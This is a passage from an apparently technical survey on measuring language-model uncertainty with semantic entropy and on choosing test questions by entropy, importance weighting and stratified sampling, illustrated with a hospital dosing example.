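*BODHI* (2026) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards against distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's output. In all four model families, reinforcement learning lowered the entropy between continuations with different meanings. In three of the four, it lowered this entropy more than the entropy between continuations that differ only in syntax. Some of the drop in entropy between meanings is desirable, because a better model gives less probability to invalid steps. But when the researchers blocked invalid steps for both kinds of model, the reinforcement learning model went from being more accurate than the distilled one to doing worse. It had apparently lost valid alternatives too, so tuning does more than concentrate probability on a standard style.

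### Calculating semantic entropy

The direct remedy is to estimate the meaning term alone. Semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually about ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
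4. Take the entropy of these totals.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because an answer can entail a less specific one. "The patient needs 5 mg of warfarin" entails "The patient needs warfarin", but the second doesn't answer a question about the dose. A small model trained for the task or a general language model with a suitable prompt can judge entailment. Either model must be given the question too, since the single word "Paris" entails nothing by itself.

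Ten answers form 45 pairs to check, each in two directions. Kuhn and colleagues reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one member of every existing group. The shortcut assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Automatic judges can violate this assumption, and the groups then depend on the order of the answers.

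If the interface returns no probabilities, evaluators can use each group's share of the samples instead. Suppose ten answers to a dosing question are all worded differently, but eight mean 5 mg and two mean 10 mg. The entropy over distinct strings is 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, while the entropy over the groups is 0.50 nats.

Published formulas for the last step differ. Kuhn and colleagues estimate semantic entropy as the equally weighted average of the groups' negative log-probabilities. With the Paris and London probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, weight each group by its rescaled probability, which gives the correct 0.33. They need to rescale because they divide log-probabilities by answer length, and the probabilities can then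 sum to more than one.

### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of base models with up to 30 billion parameters. The models answered about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 from CoQA, where the answer is in an accompanying passage. With ten samples per question, the largest model's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than sequence entropy with or without division by length. On TriviaQA, the ten samples had an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

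Base models haven't been through the training that concentrates probability, so these results don't show whether the method works on tuned ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on six instruction-tuned models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and arithmetic problems. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised sequence entropy. The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

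The experiment probably favoured semantic entropy somewhat, because the prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence". Full sentences can be reworded in more ways than a bare name or number, which adds irrelevant variation to sequence entropy. The comparison is therefore relevant to a hospital whose model writes full sentences, but if the model replies with one number, grouping answers by meaning removes little variation.

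Longer texts need an extra step, since two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and not on others. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and calculated the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

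### When the grouping goes wrong

Results from later evaluations vary much more. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.769 for semantic entropy and 0.581 for average token entropy with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. On a harder benchmark, where the model was wrong nearly every time, semantic entropy reached only 0.540.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that standard semantic entropy did worse than average token entropy, the score it was meant to improve on. They tested three text models and three models that also accept images, each on three sets of questions, with 20 samples per question. The average AUROC was 0.610 for semantic entropy and 0.640 for average token entropy, which needs only one answer per question. On WebQuestions, semantic entropy scored 0.488, slightly worse than chance.

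They attribute the problem to the entailment model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. When they gave a standard entailment model 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", its average similarity score was only 0.29. The model often treated the longer sentence as a different claim, so the method counted two meanings where there was one, and its uncertainty estimate again included the variation in wording it was supposed to remove.

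To test the explanation, Hoche and colleagues trained a new judge and changed nothing else. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the judge to place two right answers to a question close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. None of the evaluation questions came from the training set. With this judge, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 on average and from 0.577 to 0.840 on TriviaQA. The improvement is good evidence that grouping caused most of the shortfall in their tests. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 as their judge, after finding that it agreed well with human raters. That may help explain their higher figures, though the models and questions also differed.

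*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers without an entailment model, using the distances between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's content. This risks grouping answers that contradict each other. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in correct answers, a general-purpose embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. On the hospital's questions, such a model could put "5 mg twice daily" and "50 mg twice daily" in one group, giving a score of zero to a question the physician should see.

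A general language model as judge seems to do better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, where most mistakes came from splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. But even a competent judge can't determine which differences matter. In the 2024 study, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The judge put these in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain even though both answers were correct. In medicine, whether "aspirin" and "aspirin 75 mg" are the same answer depends on the question. A physician could quickly check the judge's grouping by sorting the sampled answers to 20 or 30 questions by hand.

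The same research suggests a way to improve token entropy that takes less computation. Hoche and colleagues replaced the plain average over tokens with the trained judge's weights, which favor the words that carry the answer. With a single answer per question, the AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.678, but on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it fell from 0.738 to 0.699.

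### Errors that every sample repeats

Even perfect grouping can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If all ten sampled answers are 50 mg and the right dose is 5 mg, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues built the method for errors that change with the random seed, which they call confabulations. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, and its answer is sometimes the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded errors learned from training data.

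*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. These errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew, and all four detection methods it tested had clear trouble detecting them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites the earlier paper's figures for semantic entropy: an AUROC of 0.882 on errors that varied between samples, and 0.461 on errors that didn't. The definition of semantic entropy almost guarantees a result near or below chance on consistent errors, because they have the lowest possible score. If each scored exactly zero, an AUROC of 0.461 would mean that about 92% of the right answers also scored zero.

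Common misconceptions can lead a model to repeat the same error. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.58 for distinguishing the two.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers agree more. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, an open family in which a switch turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem and measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If $n_a$ of the $n$ wrong answers give answer $a$, this is

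$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong answers, four of them identical, $C$ is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong might be ones with a single tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, and the increase remained in all nine comparisons that still had enough problems. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but disagreement between samples reveals a smaller share of them.

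Token probabilities might catch some of what agreement misses. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still assign it a low probability. The TruthfulQA experiment described earlier supports this slightly, since token entropy still did better than chance when all ten answers fell into one group. But Althoubi also found that, in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a higher answer log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

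A second model can help when it doesn't share the error. *CoE* (2026) starts from the case where several models each have low semantic entropy but give different answers. Each model's own score is then close to zero, and only a comparison between models shows the disagreement.

Semantic entropy also does not depend on which answer the physician will grade. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), a study of models that write database queries, gives an example in which four of five samples agree. The entropy of the groups is 0.50 nats whether the model shows the user one of the four or the odd one out. The share of samples that agree with the displayed answer is 80% in the first case and 20% in the second. This difference rarely mattered in the study's tests, but the share is just as easy to calculate.

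### What sampling costs

Most of the extra computation comes from generating the answers. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation different scores take for six open models. On one set of questions, semantic entropy required only 3% to 8% more computation than a sequence entropy that also requires sampling. Both took thousands of times as much as perplexity, which reuses the token probabilities of an answer the model has already written.

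Grouping the answers also takes time. In tests by Hoche and colleagues, the standard entailment judge took about 1.2 seconds per question for 20 answers, and their own judge took about 0.03 seconds. For the hospital's 10,000 questions, that is more than three hours with the standard judge and five minutes with theirs.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains small predictors, called probes, to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, which avoids sampling on every question. The method still requires calculating semantic entropy on a training set first, and it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial interfaces. A probe trained to reproduce semantic entropy will probably also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

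### Calibration over meanings

A lottery needs calibrated scores as well as a good ranking, and for free text, calibration requires a probability for each meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer. A model is calibrated over meanings if its confidence matches how often it is right.

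They ran more than 650 such experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, whether they replied in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Their good calibration is surprising because pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, without labels showing which strings mean the same thing.

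Their explanation relies on the training loss, which splits in the same way as the entropy:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(c \mid x) - \log p(y \mid c, x)$$

Suppose a base model is choosing between two meanings and gives its favourite a probability of 70% on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of all the favourite's wordings together, until they total 60%, lowers the first term from an average of 0.696 nats to 0.673 and leaves the second unchanged. A model trained for long enough on this loss should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the favourite meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, and support this with partial proofs and experiments.

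The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so the model must already be able to predict how its answers will divide among meanings. This is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but usually not for a problem that takes ten steps of reasoning. When the model can't make this prediction, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. The researchers tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. Among Qwen2.5 base models on grade-school mathematics, those whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

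Chain-of-thought reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics. Base models became underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a small lead over the others. Instruction-tuned models were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. If the hospital has the physician grade the majority vote over many chains, selecting questions with high semantic entropy would send the physician questions that the vote gets right. If the physician grades a single chain, a 60% majority for the right answer means that chain has a 40% chance of being wrong, so the high entropy score is justified.

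Many instruction-tuned models were also overconfident over meanings when they answered directly, so grouping answers by meaning doesn't remove overconfidence. To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained with direct preference optimization was clearly miscalibrated. This seems to conflict with the OLMo 2 results described earlier, in which supervised fine-tuning caused most of the miscalibration. However, the OLMo 2 figures used average token probabilities, which rise when a model uses standard phrases more consistently, even if it is no more confident in the answer. Supervised fine-tuning might mainly reduce variety in wording, while preference training might mainly reduce variety in meaning. Nobody has tested this on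 one set of models, and the two model families may simply differ.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. It could also fail on medical questions where much of the published text is out of date. A base model that is well calibrated on trivia might still give the old dose in 45 of 50 samples because most of its sources did.

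## Selecting test questions by entropy

Three studies have used entropy to choose test questions for language models, and their results conflict. Berrada and colleagues usually got more precise estimates than with random choice. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues mostly got less precise ones. Liu and colleagues saw no improvement, even after grouping answers by meaning. The studies differ in their models, their tasks, and how they handled questions with scores near zero.

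### Entropy on classification tasks

Earlier active testing methods retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of parameters. Berrada and colleagues instead put 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, or five for the longer MMLU questions, and did not retrain it or change the prompt during the test.

The main acquisition score was the expected logarithmic loss introduced earlier, or the cross-entropy between the surrogate's probabilities and the target's. Suppose the surrogate gives a film review a probability of 0.8 of being positive and 0.2 of being negative. If the target gives 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 0.64 nats. If the target gives 0.05 and 0.95, the two models disagree and the score rises to 2.41 nats. The drawback is that computing the score requires running the target on every example in the pool.

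Replacing the target's probabilities with the surrogate's means that the target has to process only the selected examples. The score then becomes the surrogate's entropy, which is 0.50 nats for the review whatever the target predicts, so it no longer reflects disagreement between the models.

The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Four of the five tasks classified sentences by the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), the tone of financial news, whether a web forum post contained hate speech, and whether a sentence was subjective or objective. The fifth was MMLU. The models chose from a fixed list of labels, so the wording of their answers could not affect the entropy. The Llama models appear to be base versions, which tend to be better calibrated than tuned ones.

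LURE corrected for the uneven sampling. Berrada and colleagues also raised any selection probability below a tenth of the uniform probability to that level, which limits the weights to about 10. If the hospital used this floor with 100 labels, a single unexpected error could add at most about 10 percentage points to the estimated error rate. In the earlier example without a floor, an error at a confidence of 0.9999 added about 97 percentage points.

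Selecting questions with the cross-entropy score reduced the squared error of the estimates by a median of 32% compared with random choice, across the four sentence tasks, four versions of the target, two surrogates and all budgets up to 400 labels. Because this figure is for squared error, the typical error was only about 18% smaller. For the hospital, that would mean a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points instead of 4. All these experiments estimated the average logarithmic loss, so a hospital that wants the percentage of wrong answers might gain more or less.

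Berrada and colleagues tested the switch to the surrogate's entropy on one pair of models, with the 7B Llama choosing examples for the 70B one, and called it "surprisingly effective". Their detailed results contain more evidence about entropy, from cases where a model chose examples for itself with the same prompt. The surrogate's and the target's probabilities were identical in those cases, so the cross-entropy score was the model's entropy.

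The table gives squared error at 100 labels as a percentage of the error from random choice, calculated from those results. All the models had labelled examples in their prompts. The first two columns of results are for plain entropy and the last two for cross-entropy.

| Task | 7B for itself | 70B for itself | 7B for 70B | Gemma for 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 63 | 49 | 62 | 51 |
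| Subjectivity | 67 | 76 | 125 | 102 |
| Hate speech | 82 | 95 | 114 | 88 |
| Film reviews | 88 | 178 | 87 | 100 |
| MMLU | 86 | 110 | 123 | 83 |

Entropy beat random choice in eight of ten cases. The last two columns show the results of using a cheap model to choose examples for an expensive one, which is closer to what most evaluators would want. Those results were mixed. On the subjectivity task, the 7B model's scores had almost no correlation with the 70B model's losses (−0.03), so they were not useful for choosing examples.

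Improvements were mostly larger for targets with no examples in their prompts, and the 32% median includes these targets. Some of them were poor classifiers: the 70B model classified only 26% of the financial news sentences correctly without examples, compared with 94% with them. The median therefore probably overstates the benefit for a target that already works well.

On MMLU, the surrogate's limited ability was a problem. The 7B Llama model answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for the 70B model, and selecting questions with the 7B model was worse than selecting them at random. Berrada and colleagues call such failures graceful, meaning that the results stay close to those of random sampling. That description is somewhat generous, because with 400 labels, using the 70B model to select its own test questions gave a squared error 40% higher than random selection. Selecting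 with Gemma, which is from a different model family, helped with 100 labels but not with 400.

### A failure traced to wrong labels

The worst result in the table is for film reviews, where the 70B model chose examples for itself. At 400 labels, its squared error was 3.4 times that of random choice. Berrada and colleagues looked at the reviews with the highest loss. The loss was above 5 nats on 45 of them, meaning the model gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%, and 75% of these labels were wrong. Of the 136 reviews with a loss above 3 nats, 67% had wrong labels. Removing the 45 reviews from the pool reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it.

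A wrong label does the most damage when the model is right and confident. Suppose an annotator mistakenly marks an enthusiastic review as negative. The 70B model is almost certain the review is positive, so its entropy is near zero and the review is rarely drawn. If it is drawn, the wrong label produces a large loss, and LURE multiplies that loss by a large weight. A weaker surrogate is less certain about the same review and gives it a higher chance of selection. This would explain why the 7B surrogate worked on film reviews and the 70B one did not.

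But the experiment does not separate wrong labels from the model's own confident errors. Berrada and colleagues filtered the pool by the target's loss, so they also removed about 45 correctly labeled reviews that the model had got badly wrong. The 136 reviews they removed made up 1.4% of the pool but at least 27% of its total loss, so the average would be easier to estimate without them by any method. The result does show that a few large losses with low scores can ruin the estimate. They affect it in the same way whether the model or the annotator made the mistake, and a hospital would have to expect both kinds of mistake.

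A hospital that runs the test once would also like to know how far off its estimate might be. Berrada and colleagues propose a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted losses already collected and measures how much their average varies. For most of their runs, intervals built this way contained the true squared error about 94% of the time once there were at least 100 labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that these intervals have no theoretical guarantee, because the bootstrap ignores the dependence between draws. The intervals also can't account for confident errors if none are among the 100 labels, since every resample will lack them too.

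### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that entropies are hard to compare between multiple-choice questions because each question has different options. LURE needs a known, nonzero chance of selection for every question and a loss for each labelled one. Neither requirement depends on what the options are, so their claim that LURE requires a fixed set of labels is too strong.

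Generative Active Testing converts each question into a statement. The model first answers the question, then GPT-4o combines the question and the model's second most probable option into a statement, which the model classifies as true or false. If the model's first choice is 5 mg and its second is 10 mg, the statement would say that the correct dose is 10 mg. The method computes the acquisition score from the model's probabilities of "true" and "false".

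The conversion made it slightly easier to tell right answers from wrong ones when the model's confidence was at least 70%. AUROC rose from 0.693 to 0.707 on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), from 0.687 to 0.721 on MedQA (medical licensing exams) and from 0.769 to 0.794 on ARC (school science).

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues then compared nine acquisition scores with random choice. They measured the area under the squared-error curve for budgets from 5% to 50% of the pool, so lower is better. The table shows the results for three of the scores. The three datasets are summarised by their geometric mean so that the one with the largest errors does not dominate.

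| Method | PubMedQA | MedQA | ARC | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.00339 | 0.00061 | 0.00058 | 0.00106 |
| Entropy | 0.01526 | 0.00055 | 0.00094 | 0.00199 |
| Cross-entropy from uniform | 0.00160 | 0.00041 | 0.00039 | 0.00064 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform | 0.03877 | 0.01035 | 0.01716 | 0.01903 |

Selecting questions by entropy gave 4.5 times the error of random selection on PubMedQA and about 10% less error on MedQA. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, the average squared error at any one budget has a standard error of about 45%. The difference on MedQA could therefore easily be due to chance. The difference on PubMedQA is much larger, although one or two runs with a heavily weighted error could account for a good part of it.

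Selecting by entropy also did worse than random choice in two further experiments. When Llama sorted news articles into four topics, a task much like those of Berrada and colleagues, selecting by entropy gave 1.6 times the error of random choice. On PubMedQA without the conversion to statements, it gave 5.2 times the error, so converting the questions did little to improve selection by entropy.

The conversion also seems to have changed what the test measured. On PubMedQA, the error of random choice was 0.0129 with the original questions and 0.0034 with the statements. Random choice doesn't use a score, so the drop suggests that the second test measured something different, how well the model judges statements. The model judged 77% of the PubMedQA statements correctly and answered 74% of the questions correctly. On ARC, the figures were 74% for statements and 80% for questions. An insurer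 that wants to know how often a model fills in a clinical questionnaire correctly could instead get a precise estimate of how often it judges statements correctly.

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute entropy's failure to the unreliable confidence of language models. They call the model Llama 3.1 8B, but their list of models gives the identifier for the base version of Llama 3 8B. If the list is right, entropy failed with a model that had never been instruction-tuned, so instruction tuning could not have caused the failure.

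### A winning score that rises with confidence

The most successful score overall was the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities. Its error was 40% lower than that of random choice on the geometric mean. With $K$ possible answers, here two, the published formula is

$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

The formula for this score gives more weight to examples on which the model is deceptively confident, as the table shows for a statement with two possible answers. According to the paper, the score gives these examples less weight.

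| Confidence | Entropy | Cross-entropy from uniform | Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.714 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 0.102 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 2.308 | 0.193 |

The score is lowest when the model is completely unsure and rises without limit as the model becomes certain. The appendix gives formulas for the other scores, but nothing in it reverses this one. Either the experiments used a different formula or the description is wrong. If the formula is right, this score, the best in the study, ranked the statements in the opposite order to entropy.

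The Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, also rises with the model's confidence. With two possible answers, it therefore ranks statements in the same order as the cross-entropy score. Yet its error was 18 times that of random choice, while the cross-entropy score beat random choice. The different scales of the two scores can explain this. Cross-entropy from uniform never falls below 0.693, and at 99% confidence it is only 3.3 times its minimum, so the chances of selection stay fairly even. The divergence falls to zero when the model is evenly split, so those statements are almost never selected, and LURE gives them huge weights when they are. If the experiments used the formulas as published, the cross-entropy score may have succeeded mainly because it avoided values near zero.

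In the same study, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the weights more directly. For one of the other scores, they grouped similar questions into clusters, picked a cluster at random, and drew a question from it by entropy. They compared LURE with a plain average of the losses. Dropping the weights cut the error from 0.00531 to 0.00166 on PubMedQA and from 0.00117 to 0.00084 on MedQA, but raised it from 0.00049 to 0.00062 on ARC. A plain average of unevenly drawn questions is biased, so its lower error on PubMedQA and MedQA suggests that the weights added more error through noise than they removed by correcting the bias.

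### Free-text answers

Liu and colleagues wanted a method for models that write out their answers. They used MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), MMLU-Pro (a harder set of exam questions), GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), and MMBench (questions about images). A smaller or weaker model served as the surrogate for a stronger one from the same family, such as GPT-5.4 Nano for GPT-5.4, and wrote ten answers to each question.

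Liu and colleagues first adapted the method of Berrada and colleagues by replacing the entropy of the first token with token entropy averaged over the whole answer. With 100 labels and LURE, this did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They suggested the two causes described earlier, variation in wording and the narrow range of scores caused by overconfidence. They also found only a moderate correlation between the surrogate's entropy and the target's, so the surrogate was often confident on questions where the target was not.

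Liu and colleagues also tried LURE with semantic entropy, which should have solved the problem if varied wording was the main cause, but it too failed to beat uniform sampling. They concluded that the importance weights were at fault, because a question that is hard for the target can dominate the estimate if the surrogate is confident about it.

### Fixed shares of the budget for groups of questions

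Their replacement is stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups called strata and draws a fixed number of questions at random from each. All questions with a semantic entropy of exactly zero go into one stratum. The others are sorted by entropy and split into four strata of equal size. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the pool's $N$ questions and has an average loss of $\bar{\ell}_h$ among its labelled ones, the estimate for the whole pool is

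$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h N_h\,\bar{\ell}_h$$

This estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one label. Within a stratum, every question has the same chance of selection, so the expected average loss of the labelled questions equals the average loss $R_h$ of the whole stratum. Multiplying each $R_h$ by the stratum's share of the pool and summing gives the average loss of the pool. The surrogate's mistakes can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

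How precise the estimate is depends on the number of labels $m_h$ in each stratum. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the standard formula for its variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_h \frac{N_h^2}{m_h}\left(1-\frac{m_h}{N_h}\right)S_h^2$$

Here $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the losses within stratum $h$. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when $m_h$ is proportional to $N_h S_h$, so larger strata and strata with more mixed results get more labels. This rule is called Neyman allocation. If all the answers in a stratum were right, one label would be enough.

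Evaluators don't know $S_h$ before labelling, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from the surrogate's answers. For each question, they take the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and $p_h$ is the average of this share over the stratum. The number of labels is then

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + \delta\right), \qquad \delta = 0.75$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a loss that is 0 with probability $p_h$ and 1 otherwise, so the formula treats agreement among the surrogate's answers as the probability of being right. In the zero-entropy stratum, all ten answers agree, so $p_h$ is 1 and the square root is 0. Without the offset $\delta$, the formula would treat that stratum as having no errors.

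Suppose the hospital's surrogate gives ten identical answers on 5,000 of the 10,000 questions. The target is wrong on 4% of these and on 30% of the other 5,000, where the surrogate's agreement averages 70%. The table compares different ways of splitting 100 labels against choosing all 100 at random.

| Rule | Labels for the unanimous half | Labels for the other half | Squared error compared with random choice |
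|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 50 | 50 | 88% |
| Offset of 0.75 | 38 | 62 | 78% |
| Neyman, with true error rates | 30 | 70 | 76% |
| No offset, minimum of one label | 1 | 99 | 718% |

The offset rule does almost as well as the ideal one because small departures from the best split make the estimate only slightly worse. Without the offset, the estimate would be far worse than with random choice, because one label would represent half the pool and an error there would add 50 percentage points to the estimate.

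### How much the new method saves

With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with uniform sampling, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. On MMLU-Redux, when a 4B Qwen-3.5 model was used to select questions for a 9B one, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 chosen uniformly, a saving of 28.0%. The savings were 26.7% on GPQA-Diamond, 21.8% on MMLU-Pro and 15.0% on MMBench, for an average of 22.9% across the four benchmarks. Each figure is for a single budget, which ranged from 30 labels on GPQA-Diamond to 340 on MMLU-Pro.

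Liu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the method contributed on MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target. Averaged over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size gave 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling. Their allocation, which uses the surrogate's estimate of the spread of losses in each stratum, lowered this to 83.7%. An oracle allocation that used the true spread gave 82.8%. About half of the improvement therefore came from dividing the pool into strata, and the rest came from the surrogate's estimates.

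At 100 labels, the method beat the oracle, with 80.7% against 85.7%. The oracle's allocation is the best possible for those strata, so apart from small rounding effects, this advantage can't be real. The figures come from 3,000 simulated tests, and if the errors are roughly normal, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 5 points is unsurprising. The advantage over proportional allocation is more convincing because it appeared at all five budgets. Differences of a point or two between versions of the method are weak evidence that one is better, yet Liu and colleagues chose five strata over eight because of a difference that small (83.7% against 85.5%).

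### Whether the score or the weights are at fault

The experiments by Liu and colleagues don't isolate either of the causes they suggested. They could have tested overconfidence by using a base model as the surrogate or rescaling the surrogate's probabilities, and wording by comparing full-sentence answers with bare option letters. Indirect evidence suggests that wording was not the whole problem. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can reduce to a fixed form, so semantic entropy was the entropy of how often each parsed answer appeared. LURE still failed with this measure, even though differences in wording couldn't affect it.

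The argument against the weights is also incomplete. With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy is either zero or at least 0.325 nats, the value when nine answers agree and one differs. Liu and colleagues note that a substantial share of questions scored zero, but they report no minimum chance of selection for LURE. Without one, the questions that scored zero would never be drawn, and the estimate would omit every error among them. Adding a tiny constant to the scores would avoid this but could produce very large weights. Berrada and colleagues had prevented both problems with their floor.

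The new method tightly limits how much the chance of selection can vary between questions. The square root in the allocation formula can't exceed 0.5, so an offset of 0.75 keeps the multiplier for every stratum between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding, no question is more than 1.67 times as likely to be chosen as any other. The method still uses importance weights, since each labelled question counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The comparison was therefore between LURE with no reported limit on its weights and a stratified method with very tight limits, so it can't show whether the strata or the limits made the difference.

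In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found that, for image classifiers, the benefit of stratifying depends on how labels are divided among the strata. They estimated the spread within each stratum with the same square-root formula, but took $p_h$ from the model's confidence and added no offset. When that confidence was uncalibrated, allocating labels by estimated spread sometimes did worse than random choice. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the stratum where the model seemed nearly certain, although results there varied considerably. Using calibrated confidence from a stronger surrogate fixed the problem. Proportional allocation, which ignores the estimated spread, was reliable throughout, and Fogliato and colleagues recommend it as the default.

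Large weights do harm only when a question with a large loss gets a low score. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues report a similar failure in their tests on two sets of images, where random choice beat LURE. They say this was probably because the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly, which inflated the weights.

Berrada and colleagues' tests on film reviews show how much the magnification matters. The 70B model's scores had a correlation of 0.285 with its own losses, and the 7B model's scores had a correlation of 0.224 with those same losses. But at 100 labels, the estimate's squared error was 178% of that from random choice when the 70B model chose the reviews, and 87% when the 7B model chose them. The 70B model's scores presumably did worse because they were much too low on a few reviews with very large losses.

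Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, avoid weights altogether by using the surrogate to predict the loss on every question and averaging the predictions. No single label can then distort the result, but any error in the surrogate's predictions goes directly into the estimate. When Berrada and colleagues tried this with their fixed surrogates, it did well on hate speech with the 70B model but did much worse than LURE in the other cases. Collecting more labels also didn't change the estimate, because the surrogates didn't learn from them.

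A simpler remedy, mixing the scores with uniform sampling, was available before the study by Liu and colleagues. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses it because near-zero uncertainty on an example with a large error would "blow up" the variance. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) chooses the mixture so that the estimate is never less precise than one from uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues could have tested their diagnosis by adding the same offset of 0.75 to LURE's scores. If LURE then matched the stratified method, the problem would have been the lack of a minimum score, not importance weighting itself.

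## Selecting training data by entropy

A test question is worth labelling if the model might get it wrong, but a training example also has to teach the model something, and a model can be uncertain for reasons that no label will change. Suppose the hospital wants to train its model on the physician's 100 answers. On one question, the model is split evenly between two doses, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. Another question asks for a kind way to tell a patient about a delay. The model has a hundred equally likely sentences for it, so the entropy is 4.61 nats. The second question ranks far higher by entropy, although one more good sentence would teach the model very little.

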